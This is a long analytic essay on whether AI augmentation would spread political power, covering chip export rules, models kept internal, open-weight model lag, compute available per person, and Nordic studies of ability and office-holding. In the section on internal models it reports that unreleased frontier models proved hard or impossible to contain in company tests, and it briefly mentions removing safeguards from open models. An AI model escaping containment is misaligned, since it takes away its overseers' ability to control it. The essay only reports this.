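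According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers subsidiaries elsewhere if their ultimate parent is in one of these places. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to around 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. OpenAI was using more than 2,000 times that amount in December 2025.

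The rule also covers chips that are already abroad if their use changes. Data centers that were serving such companies before November 19 have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". That threat can give the US leverage even over a data center in Malaysia that no US inspector could enter, because its owner will want to buy more chips.

Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, is especially exposed to US chip curbs. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company rents its training compute and prefers overseas suppliers. Unnamed people familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas access (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). That is a worst-case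 forecast, since Moonshot's suppliers may get licenses and the company could rent more chips inside China.

Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, has missed a planned November release. One reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. By controlling how customers use their models, these two private companies have slowed a foreign competitor before the new chip rule has had much time to work.

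### Models that stay inside the company

A provider can also keep its best model to itself. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 24, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than anything they sell. More than two dozen people described the debates over these models. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely, because the models have proved hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

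An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company is responsible for its own use of models, and that it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly. Neither company said it would reserve its best models for itself.

If AI companies kept their best models for internal use, users would be affected more than by any usage cap, because they would have no access to those models however much they paid or however fast their brain links were. Anthropic has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Some people see a compromise in which the companies keep the models but sell products based on them for business, science and mathematics. Customers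 would benefit from the models' work, but the companies would choose which kinds of work to offer.

The employees' safety concerns may well be justified. If so, the merge argument has a problem that wider access can't solve, because the models that give people the most power would also be too dangerous to release widely.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the main answer to developers' control over access. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can't take that copy back, change it or cap its use. The protection this gives depends on how good such models are and who can run them.

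The leading open-weight model is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on November 4. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. Kimi's score of 337 matched one that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. The lag grows every day until a better open model appears, and by December 3 it was 93 days. The best closed model scored 368 by then. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

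Most other estimates put open-weight models further behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one from the UK government's AI institute. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 tests, some of which have private questions.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
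|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Semafor, August 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, undated | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, undated | Private tests | 8–10 months |

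The difference between public and private tests matters because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Kimi's results vary in a similar way. At launch, it ranked above every closed model but one on one index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But it came 13th in a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions in which people used agents for real tasks (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). For everyday work, three months is probably too low an estimate of the lag. Even an eight-month lag would leave a user with a model that was among the best in the world earlier in the year.

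All these figures compare open models with closed ones that the public can use. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The more models they withhold from the public, the more such comparisons will understate their lead.

Kimi has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, and 问舟 writes that consumer graphics cards can't realistically run it. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has enough memory for the compressed version. The Business Times quotes a recent rental price of $7.19 per chip per hour, so the server would cost about $58 an hour, or $500,000 for a year of continuous use. A university or a large law firm could afford this, particularly since one server can serve many people at once, but a lawyer working alone could not. Anyone who rents the server also depends on another supplier,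 though one that is easier to replace.

Smaller models can run on a personal computer, where no company can switch them off. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier, though it warned that small models often do better on tests than in practice. Clement Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, calculated that the best open model that fits on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory rose from 10 to 47 on one index between May 2024 and May 2026, according to *The Hardware Stood Still*. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives June scores of 51 for the best open model of any size and 60 for the best closed one. If both sources used the same version of the same index, the best model that fits on an expensive laptop was only 4 points behind the best open model.

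But a downloaded model doesn't improve, while closed models do, so users also need developers to keep publishing new ones. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 in 2024, but offers its 2026 model Muse Spark only as a service. The best open models now come from Chinese companies, which the US chip rule and the measures against distillation are slowing down. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months. So the main alternative to American providers depends in part on chips that the US government controls and on answers from those providers' models.

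Governments may also restrict open models because nobody can recall them once they are published. People can also remove their safeguards. Epoch AI found that an open model from Z.AI could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

### How far competition protects users

Competition between providers protects customers well against poor service. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's interface for software developers was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to April 8. It was down for almost 23 hours, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99% that established cloud companies usually manage. David Hsu, who founded the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's model but moved to OpenAI because of the outages. Competition also seems to hold prices down. Kimi costs half as much per token as Anthropic's Opus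 5.5, and Anthropic made Fable 5.2 cheaper than its predecessor.

A somewhat worse alternative still gives a person most of the protection of an equally good one, as long as it has spare capacity for her. In the earlier bargaining example, a second company with equally good compute raised the person's share from 55 to 70. If she could make only 80 with its compute instead of 100, she would still get 66.7. If it had no spare capacity, she would get only 55.

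Computing capacity was scarce in spring 2026. OpenAI, GitHub and Windsurf tightened their limits or changed how they charged within weeks of Anthropic doing so, and CoreWeave began requiring smaller customers to sign three-year contracts. A user who left one provider over its caps was likely to meet new caps at the next. Alibaba, by contrast, made one of its models free, and people used nearly 1.5 trillion tokens in a day. Fast Company Middle East suggests that the company was absorbing the cost to lock in customers who would be harder to win later.

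Competition protects customers well against one company's arbitrary decision. If a provider cut off customers over their politics, for example, most could quickly switch to a rival. Competition protects them much less when all providers face the same shortage, obey the same government or keep their best models in-house for the same reasons. Open-weight models help in those cases too, but only people who have the hardware to run them, and those people have to work with a model that is some months out of date.

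## Whether there is enough compute to augment everyone

A rival provider protects a user only if it has capacity to spare, and the merge argument depends on there being enough capacity for billions of people. The supply was already large enough for ordinary chat at the end of 2025, but agents use far more compute. The AI chips that manufacturers can build through 2027 could give each person on Earth roughly 6 to 30 minutes a day with an agent running on a frontier model, or about five and a half hours with one running on a cheaper model.

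### From chips to minutes per person

Each person's share of compute depends on the number of chips, the fraction of them that runs AI for users, the number of agents each chip can run at once, and the number of people. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate the number of chips from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027. AI chips need this memory to feed data to the processor quickly, and its makers can't keep up with orders. Li and Bye convert the shipments into the equivalent number of Nvidia GB300s, then multiply by the number of agents one GB300 can run. They count an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

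The result is about 30 to 170 million frontier agents at once, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The range is wide because some frontier models need more hardware than others. Claude Fable 5 is at the low end, with 30 to 60 million. Epoch AI also expresses the total as the working hours of 140 to 720 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour week, so those figures correspond to 33 to 171 million agents. Shared equally among 8.25 billion people, that gives:

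33 million agents × 1,440 minutes ÷ 8.25 billion people ≈ 6 minutes a day

171 million agents × 1,440 minutes ÷ 8.25 billion people ≈ 30 minutes a day

At 35 tokens per second, a typical speed for a large model, an agent produces about 12,600 tokens in six minutes, or roughly 9,000 words. Much of this is reasoning that the user never reads.

The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less compute. The figure of five and a half hours comes from this estimate.

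Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays the work of real coding agents and counts how many a system can run at once without falling below a set speed. NVIDIA reports that the test used DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 20 and 60 tokens per second for each agent. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that one GB300 ran 57.5 agents, compared with 1.4 on the older H200. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300s. Each of those chips could run only one to five frontier agents, so the choice of model changes a person's share by a factor of 11 to 58, probably more than any error in the chip count.

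Estimates like this also depend on what counts as a worker. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that OpenAI alone could deploy about 7 million digital workers, but noted that a method based on the computing speed of the human brain would give only about 100,000. Counting sessions avoids guesses about the brain but doesn't measure how much useful work an agent does in an hour, which varies a lot by task.

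### If only a fifth of the chips serve users

Those shares would hold only if every chip ran agents for the public day and night. But developers need chips for research and training, and other companies use them for things like choosing ads. The five leading developers used about 38% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had used half of that for inference, their users would have had about 19% of the total.

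Li and Bye conservatively assume a similar figure, 20%, when they estimate revenue. With a fifth of the chips, the frontier share falls to between one and six minutes a day and the DeepSeek share to a little over an hour.

People may also want several agents at once. The table shows how many people the chips could serve under different patterns of use, if demand were spread evenly over the day.

| Use per person, every day | Frontier agents, all chips | Frontier agents, 20% of chips | DeepSeek agents, all chips | DeepSeek agents, 20% of chips |
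|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for 1 hour | 0.8–4.1 billion | 160–820 million | Everyone | Everyone |
| One agent for 16 hours | 50–257 million | 10–51 million | 2.9 billion | 570 million |
| Five agents for 8 hours | 20–103 million | 4–21 million | 1.1 billion | 230 million |

An agent that works for all 16 waking hours comes closest to what Musk describes, an AI that feels like a layer of one's own mind. There is enough compute to run such an agent on a frontier model for at most 3% of humanity, and for well under 1% with a fifth of the chips. Many linked users would leave their agent idle for part of the day, freeing some capacity for others. But people in one region tend to be busy at the same hours, as Anthropic's peak-hour limits showed, so chips left idle at night wouldn't relieve a shortage in the afternoon.

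Nobody is proposing to distribute the chips' output equally, and at market prices many people couldn't afford an equal share. Li and Bye calculate that a fifth of the compute would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices, or about $315 to $640 a year per person worldwide for a few minutes of compute a day. Most people could afford that in rich countries but not in poor ones.

### Why agents need so much compute

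At each step of an agent's work, the model has to take account of everything in the session so far. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) cites data from the model marketplace OpenRouter showing that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. Long agent sessions now make up most inference traffic, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026).

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes how a rack of 72 GB200 chips, the generation before the GB300, answers a request. The rack runs Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025. The chips first process the user's request, which is mostly calculation. Then they generate the answer one token at a time. For each token, they have to fetch the model's 500 gigabytes of weights from memory, along with a stored record of the session.

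One pass through the weights can serve many users, so it pays to handle their requests together. If B users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, the time in milliseconds under ideal conditions is

time = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

The 1.5 × B is the time for calculation. The 869 is the time for fetching the weights, regardless of the number of users, and 0.5 × B is the time for fetching their session records. With 100 users, the rack writes 100,000 tokens in 919 milliseconds. With 869 users, it writes 869,000 tokens in 1,304 milliseconds, which is about six times as fast. Beyond that point, calculation sets the limit, and adding users does not increase the rack's total speed.

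This puts people who want to own their hardware at a disadvantage. A law firm that runs an open-weight model on its own server will rarely keep the server as busy as a large provider would, so each token costs the firm more. The firm therefore pays for its independence from a provider in running costs as well as in the price of the server.

The rack can serve fewer users when sessions are longer. With 25,000 tokens of input, it reaches its limit at about 130 users. Epoch AI compared its formula with 111 real test runs, lowered the ideal speed by more than a third, and applied the result to all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's compute. Together, these chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second if requests contained 8,000 tokens, 6 billion at 25,000 tokens, and half a billion at 128,000.

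By one estimate, the world's AI services were processing around 5 billion tokens per second, most of them input. The chips could have handled that with a model of Kimi's size, except in the longest sessions. But they would have had to produce 16 times as much for everyone to use AI as heavily as Meta's staff. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. Shared equally, the chips' output at 25,000 tokens of input would have been about 63,000 tokens per person per day.

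### Memory, packaging and electricity

Spending more money can't quickly produce more AI chips, because AI companies already buy nearly all the high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of each in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor chips. AI companies could get more processors by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. Other buyers use so little of the memory and packaging that outbidding them would add little, so growth depends on new factories.

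Capacity for the main type of packaging rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the combined speed at which newly shipped AI chips can read their memory has been growing by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year. But a shipped chip can't be used until it has a building and a power supply, and Li and Bye warn that construction may delay some of the chips they count.

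Electricity may be the hardest limit. The world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder. In the agent benchmark, one megawatt was enough for 61,400 DeepSeek agents on GB300s. At that rate, running one agent continuously for every person on Earth would take about 134 gigawatts. That is a huge amount to build, but only about 4% of the world's average power output of roughly 3,500 gigawatts.

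Frontier agents need 11 to 58 times as much hardware. If their electricity use rises in proportion, giving everyone one would take about 1,500 to 7,700 gigawatts, which is between two-fifths and more than twice the world's electricity supply. Nobody could build that much generating capacity in a few years.

More efficient chips could change this. Koparkar, who writes for Nvidia, reports that the company's next system, Vera Rubin, does up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300. If that held for every model, frontier agents for everyone would need 50 to 260 gigawatts. The 30-fold figure is Nvidia's best case for its own product, and gains across many kinds of work will probably be smaller. Still, the GB300 was more than 20 times as efficient as the H200 on the agent benchmark, so large gains between chip generations aren't new.

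### Supply, demand and prices

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The capacity to run agents has lately grown faster, rising 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Newer chips have faster memory and faster links to one another, which matter more to agents than calculation speed alone.

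Demand has been growing faster still. In May, Epoch AI found that the number of tokens processed was rising about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. It expected a shortage that would raise the price of large models and push everyday users toward smaller ones. In October, Li and Bye suggested that there could instead be a glut. If developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, far less than the $2.6 to $5.3 trillion that a fifth of the chips could earn at current prices.

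There can be signs of both a shortage and a glut of compute, because token counts and revenue measure different things. If the price per token halves, people can use ten times as many tokens and spend only five times as much. There can also be too few chips to run the newest models in long sessions while older and smaller models are available for almost nothing.

The price of a fixed level of ability is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by a factor of about 13 each year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on an exam of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

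Prices may have fallen partly because investors are covering losses, and they could rise again if investors stop. But losses can't explain most of a 13-fold fall every year, especially since Anthropic now spends much less on compute than it earns.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline in the posted prices of more than 3,000 models, which fell by about half in a year when adjusted for quality. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, used more and more tokens per task. The estimated yearly decline changes a good deal if tests whose questions may have leaked into training data are left out.

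The two results are more compatible than they seem. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that can do a fixed job, and a buyer gets the full saving only by switching each time a cheaper one appears. Zhu's figure for completed tasks is closer to what buyers pay when they move to newer models that do more work on each task. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of a given score was falling quickly, while the newest models had become more expensive to run.

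### Today's frontier and the frontier of the day

Chips and prices suggest that the world could fairly soon give everyone an AI as good as today's best, which is a different goal from giving everyone the best AI that exists at the time. Giving every person a current frontier agent for eight hours a day would take 16 to 83 times the capacity of the chips built through 2027. If agent capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the world would reach that level two to three years after 2027, or three to four years after if only a fifth of the chips were available. Better software could shorten that time, since smaller models keep catching up with the large ones of a year or two before, though problems with memory, construction or power could lengthen it.

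The best model of the day is harder to spread, because it tends to need more compute than the one before. Suppose capacity grows by a factor s each year, and the compute that an agent on the newest model needs grows by a factor c. A person's equal share of that model after t years is then

share after t years = share now × (s ÷ c)ᵗ

If s is 4.6, someone whose share is 15 minutes a day could use the original model 24 hours a day after three years. But if an agent on the newest model needs 100 times as much compute by then, she could still use that model for only about 15 minutes a day, despite having far more compute than before.

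Developers have a reason to let c keep pace with s. With more chips, they can train a larger model or let it reason for longer, either of which makes the model more useful to customers who pay by the task. But they can't let c grow much faster than s, because a model that hardly anyone can afford earns little. So the average person's share of the frontier may stay about the same or rise slowly, but it probably won't grow nearly as fast as the supply of chips.

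An average also doesn't show who gets the newest model first. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of ability falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. They think developers can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Anyone who can afford the premium gets a head start of some months, and can buy another when the next model appears. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage, the largest models will go to the most productive uses, such as coding.

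How much this matters depends on the task. A tenant doesn't need the newest model to understand her lease, because once a model can explain it correctly, a better one adds almost nothing. Most of what people want from a doctor, a tutor or an accountant is probably like this. For such tasks, cheap access to last year's best models would raise nearly everyone's power-to, even if the richest kept their lead.

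In a lawsuit, an election campaign or a financial market, the side with the newest model keeps an advantage unless both sides' models are so good that the difference no longer affects the outcome. Demand for compute in these contests has no natural limit, because each side gains by using more than the other.

If Li and Bye's glut comes, providers with idle chips will have to compete for users, who should get better terms. But a data center's owner can also use idle chips to run agents on its own research, software or trading. The better those agents work without a person directing them, the less the owner needs users' business when it bargains with them.

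## Whether cognitive ability turns into political power

Even if there is enough compute to augment everyone, the merge argument holds only if greater cognitive ability brings greater political power. Some of the best evidence comes from Sweden and Finland, whose armies tested the reasoning of most young men for decades. Researchers have used those scores to study which men later won elections, ran large companies or earned the most. Abler men rose more often, but ability accounts for only a modest part of who reached the top. Candidates also benefit in elections from being abler than their rivals, an advantage that not everyone can have.

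### Swedish politicians

Economists had reasons to expect politicians to be less able than average. Able people usually give up a better career to enter politics, and they can benefit from good government while leaving the work to others. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) tested this prediction using Swedish register data on more than 200,000 people who ran for municipal councils or parliament between 1982 and 2010. About 50,000 of them won a seat.

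The data also include military enlistment test results for men born from 1951 to 1980. About 90% of these men took the tests, mostly at 18. A written reasoning test gave each man a cognitive score from 1 to 9. A psychologist also interviewed those who scored at least 5 and rated their leadership potential on the same scale. The men took the tests before university and any political career, so holding office can't have raised their scores.

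| Group | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above the population | Average leadership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 5.1 | – | 5.3 |
| Council candidates who lost | 5.6 | 0.26 | 5.6 |
| Councillors | 6.0 | 0.47 | 5.9 |
| Mayors | 6.4 | 0.68 | 6.5 |
| Members of parliament | 6.7 | 0.84 | 6.8 |

The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is about 1.9 points here. Scores rise with every step up in office, the opposite of the prediction. But the average member of parliament outscored only about 80% of men. Doctors and academic economists scored higher than members of parliament, though the economists' leadership scores were among the lowest of the professions compared.

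Privileged families might have produced this pattern by raising sons who both scored well and had the connections to enter politics. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore compared councillors with their own siblings. Councillors outscored their siblings on cognitive ability by 70% as much as they outscored the population, so most of their advantage did not come from a shared upbringing. The councillors' fathers had ordinary incomes on average, though the fathers of members of parliament were somewhat richer. Councillors from the poorest quarter of families outscored men of the same background by 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 0.39 for councillors from the richest quarter. Ability may therefore matter most for people from poor families.

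Swedish parties largely decide who gets their seats by ordering their candidate lists, and they tend to put abler candidates higher. Public money pays for most campaigning and goes to parties, not candidates. Most candidates who campaign for personal votes in municipal elections spend less than $600, which the party or outside donors usually cover. Sweden therefore shows how much ability can help candidates who need little money of their own.

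By a rough calculation from these averages, each extra standard deviation of cognitive ability multiplies a man's chance of sitting in parliament by about 2.3, assuming members' scores are spread as widely as other men's. A man two standard deviations above average, in the top 2 or 3%, would be 5.4 times as likely to sit there as a man of average ability, but his chance would still be only about 1 in 4,500, compared with about 1 in 24,000 for the average man.

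### Finland and the United States

Voters have more say in Finland, where parties choose the candidates but usually list them alphabetically, and each voter picks one person. In *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection*, Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues (2025) matched army test scores with six municipal elections between 1996 and 2017. Losing candidates scored 0.21 standard deviations above the population in verbal reasoning and 0.16 in arithmetic. Councillors scored about 0.35 and 0.33 above it, and members of parliament roughly three-quarters and two-thirds. These results look much like Sweden's.

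Personality mattered more than reasoning in deciding who ran. The army's questionnaire measures how much a man likes to take charge and influence others. Members of parliament scored about 1.1 standard deviations above the population on this trait. Among men who were otherwise alike on the tests, those who scored one standard deviation higher on it were 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points more likely to run. Fewer than 2 in 100 people run. Men who scored one standard deviation higher in arithmetic were less than 0.2 points more likely to run. AI could write speeches for someone reluctant to run, but that person would still have to want the job.

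The median candidate in Finland's 2017 local elections spent less than €200, and about half of voters said they knew their candidate personally.

There is less evidence from places with costly campaigns. The most useful study is *Who Becomes a Member of Congress?* (2019), in which Daniel Thompson and colleagues looked up future members of the US Congress in the 1940 census. Those who were children then had parents who earned more than twice the average. Those who were adults earned more and were better educated than their siblings. Individual ability probably helped in the United States as well, but family background seems to have mattered far more than in Sweden. The census contains no test scores, and earnings and education partly reflect luck and class, so these results can't be compared with the Nordic ones as a measure of ability. They also don't show that campaign costs caused the difference.

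### Executives and top earners

People who run large companies have power over their staff and often some influence on governments. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, studied 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company, meaning one with more than $1.3 billion in assets, was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. He was in the top 8% for personality, as army psychologists had rated it, and in the top 5% for a combination of ability, personality and height. (An extra centimeter helped a man become a chief executive about as much as 0.9 IQ points.)

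The median large-company chief executive's pay was in the top 0.1%. Chief executives of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and the three traits account for only about a tenth of that premium. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive. Over 100 times as many men with traits that good worked in lower management as ran a large company. If augmentation made many more people able enough for the top job, more people would compete for the same number of jobs.

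Ownership could make up for lower scores. Chief executives from the family that owned their company scored about half a standard deviation lower in cognitive ability than chief executives of companies without a controlling family, and the pattern was similar after adjusting for company size. Adams and colleagues suggest that families choose from a small pool of relatives, or that the relatives' connections and early experience make up for the difference.

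Researchers disagree about whether the highest earners have greater cognitive ability than those just below them. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, found that ability rises with pay among Swedish men up to about €60,000 a year, then levels off at one standard deviation above average. The top 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023) similarly reports that prestige had no connection with ability among the most respected occupations, including member of parliament.

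Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, found no such plateau in Finland, where ability rises fastest near the top of the pay scale. He and two co-authors later found the same in Norway, according to the abstract quoted by Cowen (2024) in *IQ matters more at the very top*. Terviö could not explain why Sweden was different. The disagreement matters less here because the highest earners are only moderately exceptional in ability in all three countries. In Finland and Norway, the top 1% of earners score about one standard deviation above median earners, a far smaller difference than the one between their incomes.

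### Whether leaders can be too intelligent

Intelligence makes people seem more like leaders. In the experiment in *Opening the Implicit Leadership Theories' Black Box*, this effect was strong in politics, business, the military and religion. Intelligence is less closely linked to actual leadership. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a review of earlier research, reports a correlation of around 0.20, which means that differences in intelligence account for about 4% of the differences in leadership.

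One possible reason is that too much intelligence can make a leader less effective. John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Keith Simonton (2017) gave an IQ test to 379 mid-level managers and asked people who worked with them to rate their leadership. The ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. This fit Simonton's 1985 theory that the best level of intelligence for a leader is about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average, because people have trouble following someone whose thinking is too far from their own.

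On the same scale, the average Swedish member of parliament would score roughly 113 and the median large-company chief executive 114, so most leaders are not close to being too clever. But a single augmented politician among ordinary voters might be. If everyone were augmented, the best level for a leader would rise with the average, and the advantage would again depend on how a person compared with others. However, this evidence comes from ratings of managers, not election results, and an augmented candidate could use AI to explain things more simply.

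### The argument from rank

The Swedish parliament has 349 seats, and the size of a Finnish municipal council depends on the municipality's population, so neither grows when people become more capable. If everyone's ability rises by the same amount, the candidates' ranking stays the same and the same people win.

The Finnish army's own nine-point scale changed in a similar way. Terviö describes how the average rose from 5.05 for men born in 1962 to 5.87 as later recruits did better. In 1996 the army apparently moved the boundaries between grades, so that recruits had to perform better to earn the same grade. The average fell to 5.17 from one year to the next, although recruits were still giving more correct answers than before.

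The Swedish odds can show what happens as augmentation spreads. Suppose it is worth two standard deviations, so that it multiplies a person's odds of winning a seat by 5.4, and that a share p of the population gets it at random. Since the number of seats is fixed, everyone's chance has to shrink by a common factor:

augmented person's chance = old chance × 5.4 ÷ (1 − p + 5.4p)

For everyone else, the 5.4 on top becomes 1.

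| Share of people augmented | Augmented person's chance, compared with before | Other people's chance, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 times | 0.96 times |
| 10% | 3.75 times | 0.69 times |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 0.31 times |
| 100% | The same | – |

The first people to get augmentation gain a lot, mostly because few others have it. By the time half the population has it, the rest have less than a third of their old chance. This gives holdouts a strong reason to get augmented too, as Phoenix predicts, but doing so would only restore what they had lost. Early access is also likely to go to people who can pay for the newest models rather than to people chosen at random.

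The figure of 5.4 is probably too high. It comes from differences among unaugmented people, and a high score at 18 may partly reflect health, schooling or habits that a link to an AI model wouldn't provide. But no data cover abilities far beyond the human range, and a person who had them while others did not might gain much more than this calculation suggests.

The rise in IQ scores over a century offers a rough historical comparison. In *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance*, Simonton discusses the finding that scores rose by more than 30 points, the same two standard deviations. He argues that experts often know how to solve the world's problems, but only top leaders have the power to carry out the solutions. Ordinary people did gain political power during that century as many countries extended the vote, but it would be hard to show that higher scores were the reason.

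Augmentation might also narrow the differences between people instead of raising everyone equally. If all candidates rely on the same model, parties and voters will have less reason to choose between them on ability, and things such as ambition, connections and money will count for more. This would help people who would have scored badly on the army's test, but it could hurt able candidates from poor families, who may lose their main advantage over richer rivals.

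### What abler citizens could do together

The argument from rank applies to contests for a fixed number of prizes. But citizens also share interests against the people who govern them. If everyone can check what a government does, all of them may be better protected, even though nobody has risen above anyone else. This is the best argument that augmentation would spread political power.

Suppose a town of 10,000 people overpays by €500,000 on a building contract, which costs each resident €50. Finding the problem takes 20 hours of reading, and a complaint has a one-in-five chance of getting the money back. A resident who does the work can expect to gain only €10 herself, so probably nobody does it, even though the town would gain €100,000 on average. The economist Mancur Olson described this problem in 1965. If an AI agent can read the files for €5, a single resident has enough reason to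 check them. Cheap agents could also help people with the same complaint find each other and organize.

A town's residents can use AI agents to read its files without needing an implant. Officials can use agents too, perhaps to hide a bad contract in paperwork. But almost no residents read the files now, so they may have more to gain than the officials do from agents that make the files easier to read.

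Ordinary voters are better at choosing politicians than many political scientists feared. Finnish municipal voters typically choose among 76 candidates from six parties, and the candidates they elect are abler on average than those they reject. Abler politicians might also govern better, which would benefit everyone even though the number of seats stays the same. Jokela and colleagues tested this using very close races, where luck largely decides who wins. Municipalities that by chance elected more councillors who liked to lead later had healthier finances. The estimated effect of cognitive ability was also positive, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

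Nobody has measured what augmentation does to citizens' collective power, so the closest evidence comes from education. A randomized scholarship program for girls in Kenya raised test scores and secondary schooling. *Education as Liberation?* (Willa Friedman and colleagues, 2016) found that the young women later knew more about politics and were less willing to accept authority, but were no more likely to plan to vote or to take part in their communities.

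The evidence is also mixed on whether cognitive ability protects people from manipulation. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2019) found that people who do well on a test of reflective thinking are better at telling false headlines from true ones, even when the false ones favor their own party. But Dan Kahan and colleagues found that people who were good with numbers disagreed more along party lines about data on gun control, apparently because they used their skill to defend what they already believed. An AI model that generates arguments for whatever position its user wants could widen partisan disagreement in the same way.

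Whether abler citizens take part in politics also depends on whether they can remove their rulers. After independence in 1980, Zimbabwe opened secondary school to many more Black students. Kevin Croke and colleagues (2016), in *Deliberate Disengagement*, found that those who got more schooling as a result became less likely to vote, contact politicians or attend community meetings. They were more critical of the government, but they seem to have concluded that voting would achieve nothing or only make the government look legitimate.

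## How wealth turns into political power

Rich people can influence politics without winning an election, because they can pay for lobbyists, newspapers and other people's campaigns. There is good evidence that wealth gets them a hearing from politicians, but much weaker evidence that it wins elections, as the AI industry learned after spending money on the US midterm elections of November 2026.

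### Campaign money

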